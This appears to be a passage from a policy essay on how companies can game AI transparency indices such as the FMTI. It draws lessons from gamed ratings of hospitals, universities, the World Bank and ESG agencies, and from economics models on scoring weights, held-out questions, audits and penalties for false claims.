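Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere. Bypass patients became clearly healthier in the two states with report cards, but hardly changed in the rest of the country as a whole. Bypass patients' costs also fell in neighbouring Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, but by only 1.6%. After accounting for differences between hospitals and for national trends, Dranove and colleagues estimated the effect at 3.7% to 5.3%, depending on the measure of illness and the date from which the cards might have influenced doctors.

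The report cards' results were much worse among all heart attack patients than among only those who had the operation. Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, and earlier researchers had taken a similar fall as evidence of better surgery. But among all heart attack patients, those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack became about two percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, compared with a normal rate of 9.4%. Their death rate also rose in one version of the analysis, though not significantly in the other. Healthier patients had more operations, at greater cost and with little benefit.

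An invented example shows how both results can be true. A surgeon has 100 patients, of whom 80 have a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10% risk. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If she turns away ten of the sicker patients, she can expect 2.6 deaths among the remaining 90, and her rate falls to 2.9%. But if those ten have a 15% risk of dying with a weaker treatment, expected deaths among all 100 rise to 4.1, even though her score has improved. Adjusting her rate for how ill her patients were would prevent this only if the records showed which patients were sicker.

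The report cards also did some good. More of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues warn against reading their results too negatively, because the results cover at most the first four years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop doing bypasses and others might improve.

They suggest reporting results for all patients with a given illness, not just those who have a given operation, since a surgeon can't improve that figure by refusing to operate. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there avoided sick patients, and heart failure after a heart attack became slightly less common. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the two states relied on basic hospital records, which Dranove and colleagues considered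 too unreliable to influence doctors much. Surgeons there may therefore have had little reason to game the figures.

An AI index that assesses one flagship model per company has the same flaw as a report card that counts only the patients a surgeon chose. Scoring every major release would be like counting everyone with the illness. The surgeons' case is also a reason to be wary of judging an index's success by whether the average score rises.

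### Columbia's numbers

By the 2022 edition of the U.S. News & World Report ranking of American universities, Columbia University had risen from 18th to second. The publisher relied heavily on figures that universities supplied about themselves. In February 2022, a mathematics professor at Columbia, rather than the publisher, challenged several of the university's figures in *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (Thaddeus, 2022).

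In March, U.S. News asked Columbia to support its data, including how many teaching staff it had and what share held the highest degree in their field, according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side (2022). Columbia announced in June that it wouldn't submit data for the next ranking. A week later, U.S. News took away Columbia's second-place ranking because the university had failed to answer repeated requests for evidence, the student news site Bwog reported.

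On 9 September, Columbia admitted that it had submitted incorrect figures on class sizes and on its teachers' degrees. Class size counted for 8% of a university's score and degrees for 3%, according to BestColleges' *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*. The new list that month put Columbia in 18th place. The 16-place drop doesn't measure how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank, because U.S. News told reporters that it no longer trusted Columbia's data and hadn't used it.

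After a public accusation, U.S. News asked Columbia for evidence and removed its rank when none arrived. This stopped Columbia from advertising second place, but it depended on a professor willing to embarrass his employer, and it didn't establish what had gone wrong. U.S. News had no way to make Columbia answer, and The Morningside Post's *U.S. News whistleblower says ‘no one has taken responsibility’* reported that the university had not publicly explained how the errors arose or how it would prevent more.

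This is the closest of these cases to the FMTI, which is also a private ranking that relies on voluntary answers. The FMTI has the advantage of publishing every answer in full, so employees, customers and rivals can challenge specific sentences. But a company that gets caught could stop taking part, as Columbia did, which is another reason to score companies from public evidence whether or not they cooperate.

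### When the rating body itself comes under pressure

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how their regulations treat companies, and the alleged manipulation took place inside the bank itself. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the bank had hired, examines improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

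China was due to rank 85th in the 2018 edition. In the days before publication, people at the bank looked for ways to raise its position, including counting Hong Kong's data as part of China's, according to a summary of the findings in *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. When these efforts failed, staff changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China ranked 78th.

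The lawyers alleged that Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior executive at the bank and later head of the International Monetary Fund, had become directly involved. She said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. According to the report, as quoted in the magazine CFO, she thanked a research director for doing his "bit for multilateralism". The director took this to mean that he had helped avoid angering China while the bank was negotiating an increase in its funds.

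According to the business news site Verdict, the bank risked losing money from China and Saudi Arabia. China held only 5.3% of the bank's shares but produced almost 19% of the world's economic output, so it could contribute much more in future. Saudi Arabia paid the bank for lucrative advisory work. According to the investigation, managers told staff to improve Saudi Arabia's result after concerns that Jordan had beaten it.

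Payroll records or audits of the governments' data wouldn't have prevented this, because the changes were made after the data reached the bank. People inside the bank reported the irregularities in June 2020, and the investigation began the following January. After publishing the lawyers' report in September 2021, the bank scrapped the ranking and said it would develop a new approach. This stopped the manipulation, but countries whose data nobody had altered also lost the comparison.

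Some of the same conditions could arise at AI indexes, though no evidence has come to light that anyone at one changed a score to please a company. Index teams negotiate with companies over draft scores and need their cooperation for the next edition. A university or charity that publishes an index might also want donations, research contracts or access to models from the companies it scores. An index can protect itself by naming its funders, keeping fundraisers away from scorers, and publishing a dated reason for every score that changes after the first draft. Such a log would at least have shown readers that three of China's results had changed shortly before publication.

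### Many raters instead of one

Investors use sustainability ratings to judge how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. The agencies that sell these ratings often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) sorted 709 indicators from the agencies into common categories to find out why.

Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, because agencies judged the same subject by different evidence. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by whether it has a written code of conduct, while another counts how often problems occur. A further 38% came from scope, because some agencies considered subjects that others ignored. Only 6% came from the weight they gave each subject, so agreeing on weights alone would barely reduce the disagreement.

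The two main AI indices also rate how companies treat whistleblowers using different evidence, so a company could score well on one and badly on the other, and advertise only the better result.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard for sustainability ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research on better ones. They don't test this prediction, but their argument is a good one, since a company can tailor its documents to one rubric more easily than to five. They also find that the conflicting ratings still contain useful information, especially about the link between sustainability and share returns. The drawback of keeping multiple ratings is that buyers have to look at several, and most buyers won't.

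*Aggregate Confusion* also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the company's scores on individual subjects. A company with a good reputation could therefore get credit for things it hadn't done especially well. This could easily happen on the Future of Life Institute's panel, because a reviewer who grades Anthropic in several domains may carry an impression from one to the next. The institute could check by asking some reviewers to grade evidence with the company's name removed, though experts would often guess which company it was.

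### Scoring disclosure in foreign aid

The Aid Transparency Index is the index most similar to the FMTI outside AI, because it scores what organisations publish rather than how well they work. Publish What You Fund, a British non-profit, uses it to rate governments and other donors on the information they release about their aid. The 2020 edition covered 47 donors on 35 indicators, or 1,645 scores, compared with 1,300 in the 2025 FMTI. In *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*, Weaver (2020) describes hundreds of hours a year spent gathering and validating the data.

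In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) compared donors' transparency before and after the index began to cover them, and conducted more than 150 interviews. They concluded that the index changed some donors' behaviour, mainly through professional norms, learning inside the organisations and pressure from peers. That fits the FMTI team's report that companies set up internal processes to answer its questions. But donors' responses varied widely, as they emphasise in a correction to the article. Honig and Weaver tested the effect of being in the index, so we can't tell from their study how much of the improvement came from the checks on published data.

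Better evidence exists on the effect of letting outsiders challenge a refusal to release information. In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?*, Honig, Lall and Parks (2020) examined about 20,000 aid projects in 183 countries. Many aid agencies have policies that let the public request information, but officials might refuse requests that would expose poor work. Projects did better under policies that let people appeal to an independent body. Without a right of appeal, the policies made no measurable difference.

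This is a correlation, and agencies that accept independent appeals may be better run in other ways. But it is directly relevant to an AI index that gives a developer a point for saying that a contract or trade secret prevents an answer. The developer alone currently decides whether that reason applies, and outsiders can't ask an independent person to rule on it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

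The remedies with the most support all have some equivalent for AI developers, but each would be harder to put into practice.

| Remedy | Evidence elsewhere | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use administrative records instead of self-reports | Payroll data exposed gaps in nurse cover | Invoices and logs for computing power | The records are private and have no common format |
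| Give a low score for missing evidence | Nursing homes without payroll data got one star | No credit for an answer or test that a company blocks | The company may leave the index altogether |
| Count every case, not just chosen ones | No clear avoidance of sick patients in two states, though their report cards were weak | Assess every major release | Companies release many versions, some of them only to a few customers |
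| Allow independent appeals against refusals | Aid projects did better | An outside reviewer rules on claims of secrecy | No general right to the information |

The most serious difference is that there are so few AI developers. The researchers who estimated inflation in nursing homes had more than a thousand homes to compare, and most of them were probably honest. If the same share of companies inflated their answers to the 2025 FMTI, that would be only one or two of the 13, too few for any statistical model to identify. Dranove and colleagues could also compare two states that had report cards with dozens that didn't. The main AI indices score most of the leading developers, which leaves almost no unscored developers to compare them with. Readers therefore can't expect the kind of proof that exists for surgeons, and an index has to rely more on checking individual claims.

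AI products also change much faster. A bypass operation in 1994 was similar enough to one in 1990 for researchers to compare their results. By contrast, the FMTI rewrote most of its indicators for 2025, and most companies had a new flagship model. The nursing-home agency took ten years to replace self-reported staffing with payroll data. If an AI index took that long to correct companies' answers, the models they described would no longer be in use.

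Payroll data worked partly because every nursing home already keeps similar records of what it pays its staff. AI developers have bills for electricity and rented chips, but they may divide the same costs differently between training, research and customer service. There is no standard record of how many people tested a model for dangerous abilities or what they found. An auditor would first have to establish what each company's records mean.

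Nursing homes also had little choice but to cooperate. Medicare pays many of their bills, so the agency that rates them can insist on seeing their records. Participation in the FMTI is voluntary, and in 2025 most invited companies wrote no report. Even California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to answer an index's questions. Until a law does, an index that demands better evidence may drive companies away, as happened with U.S. News and Columbia.

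AI is easier to check than surgery or nursing care in one respect: anyone with an account can put the same thousand questions to a developer's model on the day it comes out and again a month later, without needing the developer's permission. A researcher can't repeat an operation with a different surgeon to compare the results, or watch a nursing home every weekend.

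## Weights, changing indicators and hidden criteria

Better records and independent appeals would need the developers' cooperation, but the publisher of an index decides alone which questions to ask, how much each counts and when to reveal them. Economists and computer scientists have studied how such choices affect people who want a high score.

### Why effort goes to the cheapest points

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks. If an employer rewards only the tasks that are easy to measure, workers neglect the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test results has less reason to spend time on anything the test doesn't cover. The employer may then do better to pay a fixed wage, even if some of the work can be measured well.

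A company responding to an index faces a similar choice. Suppose an index has 60 documentation indicators, which cover policies and general descriptions, and 40 substantive ones, which cover facts such as measured energy use. Each documentation answer takes one unit of effort, and each substantive answer takes five. The company has 60 units available.

| Points per indicator | Score if all effort goes to documentation | Score if all effort goes to substance |
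|---|---|---|
| 1 for each type | 60 | 12 |
| 1/3 for documentation, 2 for substance | 20 | 24 |

With equal weights, the company scores 60 and discloses nothing substantive. With the second set of weights, the maximum is still 100, but 12 substantive answers now earn more than 60 documents. For weights to have this effect, substance must earn more points per unit of effort:

(points for a substantive answer ÷ its cost) > (points for a documentation answer ÷ its cost)

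Here, substantive answers earn 2/5, or 0.40, points per unit, slightly more than the 1/3, or 0.33, for documents. If substantive answers actually took seven units, they would earn only 0.29 points per unit, and the company would go back to writing documents. The publisher therefore needs a fair estimate of how many units answers take, which differs between companies. A developer in a copyright case, for example, risks far more by describing its training data than IBM does. Weights also matter less to a company with plenty of staff, since 260 units are enough to answer everything.

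The 2025 FMTI results give a rough idea of which answers are hard for companies to give. On average, companies earned 69% of the points on acceptable use policies, 26% on computing power and 15% on the properties of their training data. But a publisher shouldn't give answers the most weight just because they are the rarest. Three companies disclosed an organisation chart for the teams behind their models, fewer than the four that published risk tests on time, but few readers would consider the chart more important.

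In an article published by EleutherAI, critics of the 2023 index said a company could have scored 82 by copying what its rivals already did, while a model with open data, weights and tests could have scored as little as 30. They preferred to work with developers on specific tools and policies rather than publish any score. Publishing the answers without a total score would give companies less reason to game the index, but also less reason to answer.

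### When a scoring rule can encourage real work

The example assumes that only substantive work can earn a substantive point. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model a case where people can get the same result by useful work or by gaming. A person who knows the scoring rule divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities to get the highest score. The evaluator sees only the results, such as test marks, which rise with effort at a steady or diminishing rate. The evaluator knows how effort affects the results and never lowers a score because a result has improved.

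Their main example is a student graded on a test and homework. An hour of study adds two points to each mark. An hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying homework adds three to the homework mark only. Cheating is therefore the quickest way to raise either mark. But if each counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade (2 × ½ + 2 × ½), while an hour of either kind of cheating adds only 1.5 (3 × ½). If these rates stay constant, study is the better choice when the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

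If cheating and copying were worth five points an hour instead of three, no weights would encourage studying. The student could replace an hour of study with 0.4 hours of cheating and 0.4 hours of copying, get the same marks, and have 0.2 hours left over to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no scoring rule of this kind can encourage a useful activity if some mix of other activities produces results at least as good with less effort. If no such mix exists, a weighted sum can encourage it, so a more complicated formula can't succeed where every weighted sum fails.

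Suppose a company can answer eight indicators in an AI index either by making an inventory of its training data, which takes five units of effort, or by writing a vague paragraph for each indicator, which takes one unit per paragraph. The scorers accept both. If the indicators have equal weights, the company will make the inventory, because it takes less effort than eight paragraphs. If the inventory answered only three indicators, the paragraphs would take less effort, and the publisher would have to tighten the rubrics, because changing the weights wouldn't help.

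An index should therefore include groups of questions that a company can answer from one set of good records, but that a company without them has to answer separately. The FMTI's questions on computing power, hardware, energy and cost partly work like this, because a company with proper logs can answer them all, while a company inventing its answers would also have to make them consistent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always want a higher score, but some large AI developers may only want to avoid ranking near the bottom. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only need to pass with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully understand the rule. If a developer only wants to avoid a low ranking, better weights could change which points it collects, but it would still stop collecting them once it felt confident of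 avoiding one.

### Giving less weight to data that companies can manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how strongly a decision should depend on data that people can manipulate. Their examples include banks that use credit scores and search engines that rank websites. Applied to an index, their model would say that a company's observed score x is its natural score η plus some manipulation:

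x = η + mβγ

Here γ is the company's gaming ability, β is how much weight others give the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. Companies manipulate more when others give the score more weight. The damage comes from differences in gaming ability. If every company exaggerated by the same amount, a customer could subtract it.

In Frankel and Kartik's worked case, natural scores and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, and m is 1. After a correction for the average amount of manipulation, their formula for the mean squared error reduces to (1 − β)² + β⁴.

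| How the evaluator treats the score | Weight (β) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjusts the weight until it fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it, and most of the improvement comes from simply allowing for manipulation. Lowering the weight below 0.68 then cuts the error by another 9%. Because 0.68 already fits the data, a slightly lower weight does almost no direct harm, and companies respond to it by manipulating less, which makes the data more accurate.

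The evaluator should not raise the weight again, even though the data are more reliable at 0.59 and the weight that fits them best is now 0.74. If it switched to 0.74, companies would manipulate more and the data would get worse. An index team should therefore announce its weights for several editions and keep to them. A single customer can't get the same benefit by trusting the scores less, because developers won't change their answers for one buyer.

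*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) simulates what can happen without such a commitment. An evaluator predicts an outcome from three kinds of behaviour and refits the weights after each round of manipulation. The weight on the first behaviour went from 3.04 to 0.06, back to 3.11, then down to 0.12. The prediction error swung between about 4,000 and 600, and after 1,000 rounds it was about 11,600, compared with 0.27 for the original weights without manipulation. These figures depend on the simulation's invented data, but an index team could run into the same problem if each year it gave more weight to whatever had best separated companies the year before.

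Frankel and Kartik assume that manipulation produces nothing of value. That assumption fits indicators that a company can satisfy with a well-written paragraph, but not a question about energy use if it leads the company to measure its energy use and publish the figure. Giving that indicator less weight would weaken a useful incentive. The argument for low weights therefore applies to the documentation indicators in the earlier example, but not to the substantive ones.

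### Keeping the weights uncertain

Choosing weights is difficult when only the company knows which answers are easy for it to give. Ederer, Holden and Meyer study this problem with two tasks in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018). An agent who knows the weights will concentrate on whichever task takes less effort. A risk-averse agent who is uncertain which task will earn more has a reason to work on both. They find that in some environments uncertain weights work better than known ones and eliminate the evaluator's entire loss from not knowing which task is easier for the agent. The drawback is that the agent bears more risk.

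Suppose an index covers data and testing. After companies submit their answers, a coin toss decides which subject earns 1.5 points per answer and which earns 0.5. A company has 40 units of effort to spend. Each answer on data takes 1 unit, and each answer on testing takes 1.25. If the company answers only questions about data, it scores either 60 or 20, for an average of 40. If it splits its answers evenly between the two subjects, it scores about 36 however the coin lands.

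A company that cares only about its average score will still ignore testing. One that fears a very low rank, as the FMTI team thinks large developers do, will give up four points on average to avoid the risk of scoring 20. But it will do this only if the two subjects cost similar amounts. If answers on testing cost 5 units each, an even split would earn 13 points, less than the 20 the company would get from data alone after an unlucky toss. Uncertain weights would therefore do little to encourage substantive answers that cost five times as much as documents.

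A public index's rankings would also depend partly on luck. OpenAI finished only three points ahead of DeepSeek in the 2025 FMTI, and the two companies did well on different subjects. Chance could therefore have reversed their order, and customers would have learned nothing from the change.

### Profiles, minimum levels and graded points

The two companies' results by subject are more useful than their totals.

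| Share of points earned, 2025 FMTI | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0% | 44% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 0% |
| Safeguards for customers' use | 100% | 0% |
| Total score | 35 | 32 |

A researcher who wants to know how a model works will learn more from DeepSeek, while a business worried about misuse will learn more from OpenAI. A profile of scores by subject also makes it harder for a company to use a high score in one subject to hide a low score in another. Wan and colleagues publish these percentages, but readers are more likely to remember the totals. An index could publish only the profile, although journalists would probably calculate totals themselves, and companies would advertise their highest score.

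A minimum level is stricter, because high marks elsewhere can't make up for missing it. AI21 Labs came third in 2025 with no points for the properties of its data. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer earned points in all 15 main subjects for which Wan and colleagues give percentages. If a place in the top group had required at least one point in each subject, AI21 Labs would have had a strong reason to disclose the size of its training data.

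Minimum levels also require the publisher to know less than weights do about how much effort each indicator takes. If every indicator is worth one point and documentation points count only after ten substantive answers, the earlier company with 60 units of effort would use 50 on ten substantive answers and ten on documents, for a score of 20. It would still give ten substantive answers if each took six units instead of five. But a smaller company with 40 units could give only eight answers at five units each, so it could score no more than 8 however many documents it wrote. A large company would put any effort left after reaching the minimum into documents. The publisher should therefore set the minimum low enough for small developers to reach, and combine it with weights.

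The Future of Life Institute averages its safety grades across six domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing partly offsets its D+ for existential safety. To limit this, the institute could cap each company's overall grade at one full letter above its lowest domain grade. The cap would have caused little disruption in July 2026, changing only Meta's grade, from D+ to D. In later editions, it would stop a company from getting a B overall while failing one domain.

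Graded points can reflect a decline in the quality of an answer, which yes-or-no points can't. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025, it said it had trained a newer model on about 1,500 processors and gave a rough split between Nvidia and Google. Wan and colleagues cite this as an answer that became less precise without any effect on the score.

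Part-points can make gaming easier, though. Suppose a full answer takes five units of effort and earns one point, while a vague one takes one unit and earns a third of a point. With 40 units, a company could give eight full answers for 8 points or 40 vague ones for about 13. If each vague answer earned only a tenth of a point, 40 would earn 4 points. An answer that takes a fifth of the effort should therefore earn less than a fifth of the credit. Part-points would also make scorers disagree more often, because they would have to judge how good an answer was as well as whether it passed. Part-points work best for numbers, where the rubric can specify how precise a figure must be for each level of credit.

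### What hidden questions can measure

Companies have time to prepare for indicators that stay the same. A publisher can replace some indicators in each edition, so that answers written for old questions stop earning points. But companies still see the new questions and the sample answers before they reply.

A publisher needs held-out indicators, which it keeps secret until scoring, to find out what companies disclose when they don't know the questions in advance. Makers of some safety benchmarks already keep test prompts secret in this way. The difference between a company's results on announced and held-out indicators shows how much its score depends on preparation.

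To measure this gap fairly, the publisher could write 40 new questions and choose at random which 20 to announce. If it chose them by hand, one set might be harder than the other. The publisher would also have to score both sets from the same kind of evidence, such as documents already public on a certain date. Otherwise, a company that could write answers only to the announced questions would show a gap even if it hadn't gamed the scorecard.

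A large gap isn't proof of gaming, because a company may have learned from the announced questions what to publish. Someone therefore has to read the answers and decide which ones outsiders can use. These results are invented:

| | 20 announced indicators | 20 held-out indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 14 | 8 |
| Answers that outsiders can use | 10 | 7 |
| Empty answers | 4 | 1 |

The gap is six points out of 20, or 30 percentage points. The company earned three of the six by publishing useful facts because it knew the questions, which is the kind of disclosure the index is meant to encourage. It earned the other three with empty answers, so the estimate of gaming is 15 percentage points. The estimate leaves out false answers, because a reader can't recognise them without checking other evidence.

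The estimate would be very uncertain for one company in one year. With 20 questions in each set, chance alone could move the gap by about 29 percentage points in either direction. Combining three editions would reduce this to about 17 points. Comparisons between companies are more reliable because they all face the same questions, so a held-out set that was too hard would widen every company's gap.

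The 2023 FMTI scored companies on what they had already published, while the 2024 edition used companies' own answers to the same 100 questions. The average score of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI rose from 38 to about 50. This gain shows how much scores can rise when companies know the questions and can write the answers. It can't be used to estimate gaming, because the method changed and companies also made many new facts public.

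### The costs of secrecy and change

Hidden criteria conflict with the purpose of an index meant to get companies to publish more. A company can't decide to measure its water use for an index if it doesn't know the index covers water use. It may publish a great deal and still not earn the points, or publish nothing because it can't predict what would count.

Companies can also reasonably object to losing points under a rule they never saw. The critics of the 2023 index complained that it scored documents against a format that had not been fully explained. BLOOM-Z, for example, lost a point for not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although its research paper included this information. The complaint would have been even stronger if the criteria had been deliberately secret.

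Hidden criteria are also hard to keep secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that people can work out a hidden rule from the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders. An index team shares its draft indicators with advisers and outside reviewers, and staff change jobs. Wan and colleagues disclose that one of the FMTI's lead researchers joined Google in October 2025, and say that the scores were already final and that he took no further part. But if the team had kept a stock of secret questions for the next edition, he would have taken his knowledge of them to a company the index scores.

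Frequent changes to indicators also make it hard to tell whether companies are becoming more open. In the 2025 FMTI, 55 indicators were new, 36 were revised versions of old ones, and nine were unchanged. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, but these changes mean the two figures are not directly comparable.

The set of companies also changed, which makes a big difference. Nine companies have scores for both years, and Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare eight of them. The average for those eight fell from about 53 in 2024 to 47 in 2025, a drop of 6 points rather than 17. Without IBM, the average for the other seven fell by 11. These smaller falls still combine changes in openness with changes in the questions.

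The nine unchanged indicators are too few for a separate score, because a single answer would move it by 11 points. But freezing all 100 indicators would have been worse, because the old set had no questions about synthetic data or the protocols that AI agents use, and developers would have kept earning points for answers such as "text generation".

### A fixed core with a changing remainder

An index could divide its 100 questions into three parts.

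| Part | Questions | When companies see them | Do they count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 60 | Several editions ahead | Yes |
| Announced remainder | 20, new each time | Before they answer | Yes |
| Held-out remainder | 20, new each time | After scoring | No, but the publisher reports the gap |

The publisher would base claims about trends only on the core, and only on companies it had scored in both editions. One answer would then move a company's core score by 1.7 points instead of 11. When a core question went out of date, the publisher could ask both the old and new versions for one edition to see how much the new wording changed the results.

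This design answers most of the fairness objection, because companies would have guidance on all 80 questions that affect their scores and wouldn't lose points on questions they hadn't seen. The publisher could also name the subjects of the held-out questions in advance, and publish the questions and answers afterwards so that companies could correct mistakes.

The gap would still matter to a company, because customers would see it next to the score. The publisher should average each company's gap over three editions and print the margin of error. Until three editions are out, it should report only the gap for all companies together, because a single year's result could unfairly damage one company's reputation.

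The core is the part most open to gaming, since companies would have years to perfect their answers. It should therefore consist mainly of questions that a company can answer most easily by doing the work, such as those asking for the size of its training data or the code for its risk tests. These questions should have high weights, and both the questions and the weights should stay fixed. Questions about policies and general descriptions should mostly go in the part that changes, with low weights. A few simple minimums, such as at least one answer on risk testing, would keep companies that don't meet them from reaching the top.

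Scoring would take about as much work as it does now, since each company would still have 100 answers. The publisher would have to write 40 new questions, fewer than the 55 that the FMTI team wrote for 2025, but it would have to do so for every edition and have outsiders review the new questions.

If the held-out questions leaked, a company could prepare for both sets, and its gap would shrink. A large gap is therefore better evidence that a company prepared for the announced questions than a small gap is that it didn't. The publisher could reduce the risk of leaks by letting only a few people see the held-out questions and by using each one only once.

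## Audits, evidence and penalties for false claims

Well-chosen weights and held-out questions mean that empty answers earn fewer points, but a company can still answer a good question falsely. The FMTI's scorers and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accept most claims without checking them. To catch and deter false claims, someone would have to ask for evidence, check at least a sample of it, and set penalties that outweigh the benefit of lying.

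### Levels of evidence

A claim can rest on five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. A bare statement, such as a figure for computing power in a company's report
2. A supporting document, such as a written policy or an invoice
3. A public artefact that anyone can examine, such as the model's weights
4. Inspection, in which an outsider looks at private records or systems and reports on them
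5. Reproduction, in which an outsider repeats a measurement and gets the same result

This order doesn't suit every claim. A company's published terms of use fully prove that it has them, but an outsider who spends an afternoon reviewing its training records may miss a lot.

| Indicator | Best evidence | What the index checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the final training run (FMTI) | Bare statement | That the answer has a figure, a unit and a method | The company's logs |
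| Quality of whistleblowing policy (Future of Life Institute) | Supporting document, or a survey answer if the policy is private | How the policy compares with good practice | Whether managers follow it |
| Open weights (FMTI) | Public artefact | That anyone can download the weights | Whether customers who use the model online get the same version |
| External safety testing before release (Future of Life Institute) | Inspection | Who tested the model and what access they had | Whether the tests were any good, except through the reviewers' own judgement |
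| Reproducible risk tests (FMTI) | Reproduction, if anyone tries it | That the company has published its code and prompts | Whether running them gives the published result |
| HELM Safety (Future of Life Institute) | Reproduction | The model's answers to a fixed set of prompts | Whether the developer trained the model on those prompts |

Most FMTI points need only the first level of evidence. The main exceptions are six indicators that require a public release, such as the model's weights, and three that require published code and prompts for tests. A company could earn most of the other 91 points with a written answer. Sending an inspector to confirm each one would be wasteful, but the index could print the level of evidence beside every point so that customers could see how many of IBM's 95 points rest on IBM's word alone.

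*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for whole audits instead of single claims. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, led the work. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it for all developers of advanced models. Level 2 gives auditors more private information and covers the company's practices as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't technically feasible yet, so even the best audits available today aren't guaranteed to expose a company determined to deceive its auditors.

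Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and could get more work if audits became common. But the scale would also help customers, because it would make it harder for a company to advertise a light review as a thorough one. The paper also recommends that audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

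### Spot checks and penalties

An auditor could check the records behind a random sample of answers, since nobody could inspect the records behind all 1,300 a year. The auditor should choose the sample only after companies submit their final answers, so that companies can't take extra care with the answers that will be checked.

Suppose a company makes 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and an auditor checks 10. The first check misses the false claims with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99, and so on. The chance of finding at least one is

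1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91) ≈ 0.67

With 20 checks, the chance rises to 90%.

Now suppose each false claim is worth one point. If the auditor finds one, it checks all the company's other claims too, so the company loses every false point and pays a penalty as well. Lying stops being worthwhile when the penalty exceeds

points gained × (chance of escape ÷ chance of discovery)

For ten false claims and ten checks, this is 10 × 0.33 ÷ 0.67, or about 5 points. For a single false claim it is 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 points.

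| Claims checked | False claims | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 67% | 5 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 4 points |
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 1 point |

Deterring a company from telling one lie takes a larger penalty than deterring it from telling ten. A company that tells ten lies can gain ten times as much, but it loses all ten points if the auditor finds any one of them. A single lie gains little but goes unnoticed nine times out of ten. An index that covers ten claims should therefore set its penalty slightly above 9 points, which is enough to deter both.

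The full check after a first discovery is essential because, without it, ten checks would find one of the ten false claims on average, and the company would keep its points for the other nine. To cancel that gain, the penalty would have to be 9 points for each false claim found.

A nine-point penalty would be harsh for an honest mistake. If a careful company makes two mistakes in 100 answers, there is a 19% chance that a sample of ten will include at least one of them. Companies do make such mistakes, and the impossible safety score of 8.15 in IBM's report is an example. A company that makes an honest mistake should lose the point and publish a correction. The penalty should apply only if the company had no reasonable basis for its answer. Checking 20 answers instead of ten would also help, because the penalty could then fall to just over 4 points.

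These figures assume that a check always exposes a false claim. If checks exposed only half of the false claims they examined, because records were incomplete or forged, the penalty with ten checks would have to rise to 19 points for one false claim and about 15 for ten. Good records therefore matter as much as the number of checks, as the payroll data on nursing homes showed.

If refusing a check meant losing only the point in question, a company that had lied would always refuse. The index's publisher should therefore respond to a refusal by checking all the company's other claims and reporting publicly that it refused. Companies with a real need for secrecy could let an inspector see the records under a confidentiality agreement.

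### What AI agents can check

Ten checks for each of 13 companies would come to 130 a year. AI agents could do some of this work, and the FMTI's 2025 trial of an agent gives an idea of which parts suit them. The agent could run up to ten web searches for each indicator, limited to sites such as the company's own website and its GitHub pages, and could read long PDFs. It returned the evidence it found, a list of what was missing and a suggested score. The FMTI team used the evidence but decided all the scores itself.

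The averages below cover the six companies whose reports the team wrote. They show on how many indicators the agent found more than the people did, or the reverse.

| Part of the index | Agent found more | People found more |
|---|---|---|
| Data, labour and computing power | 0.5 | 2.8 |
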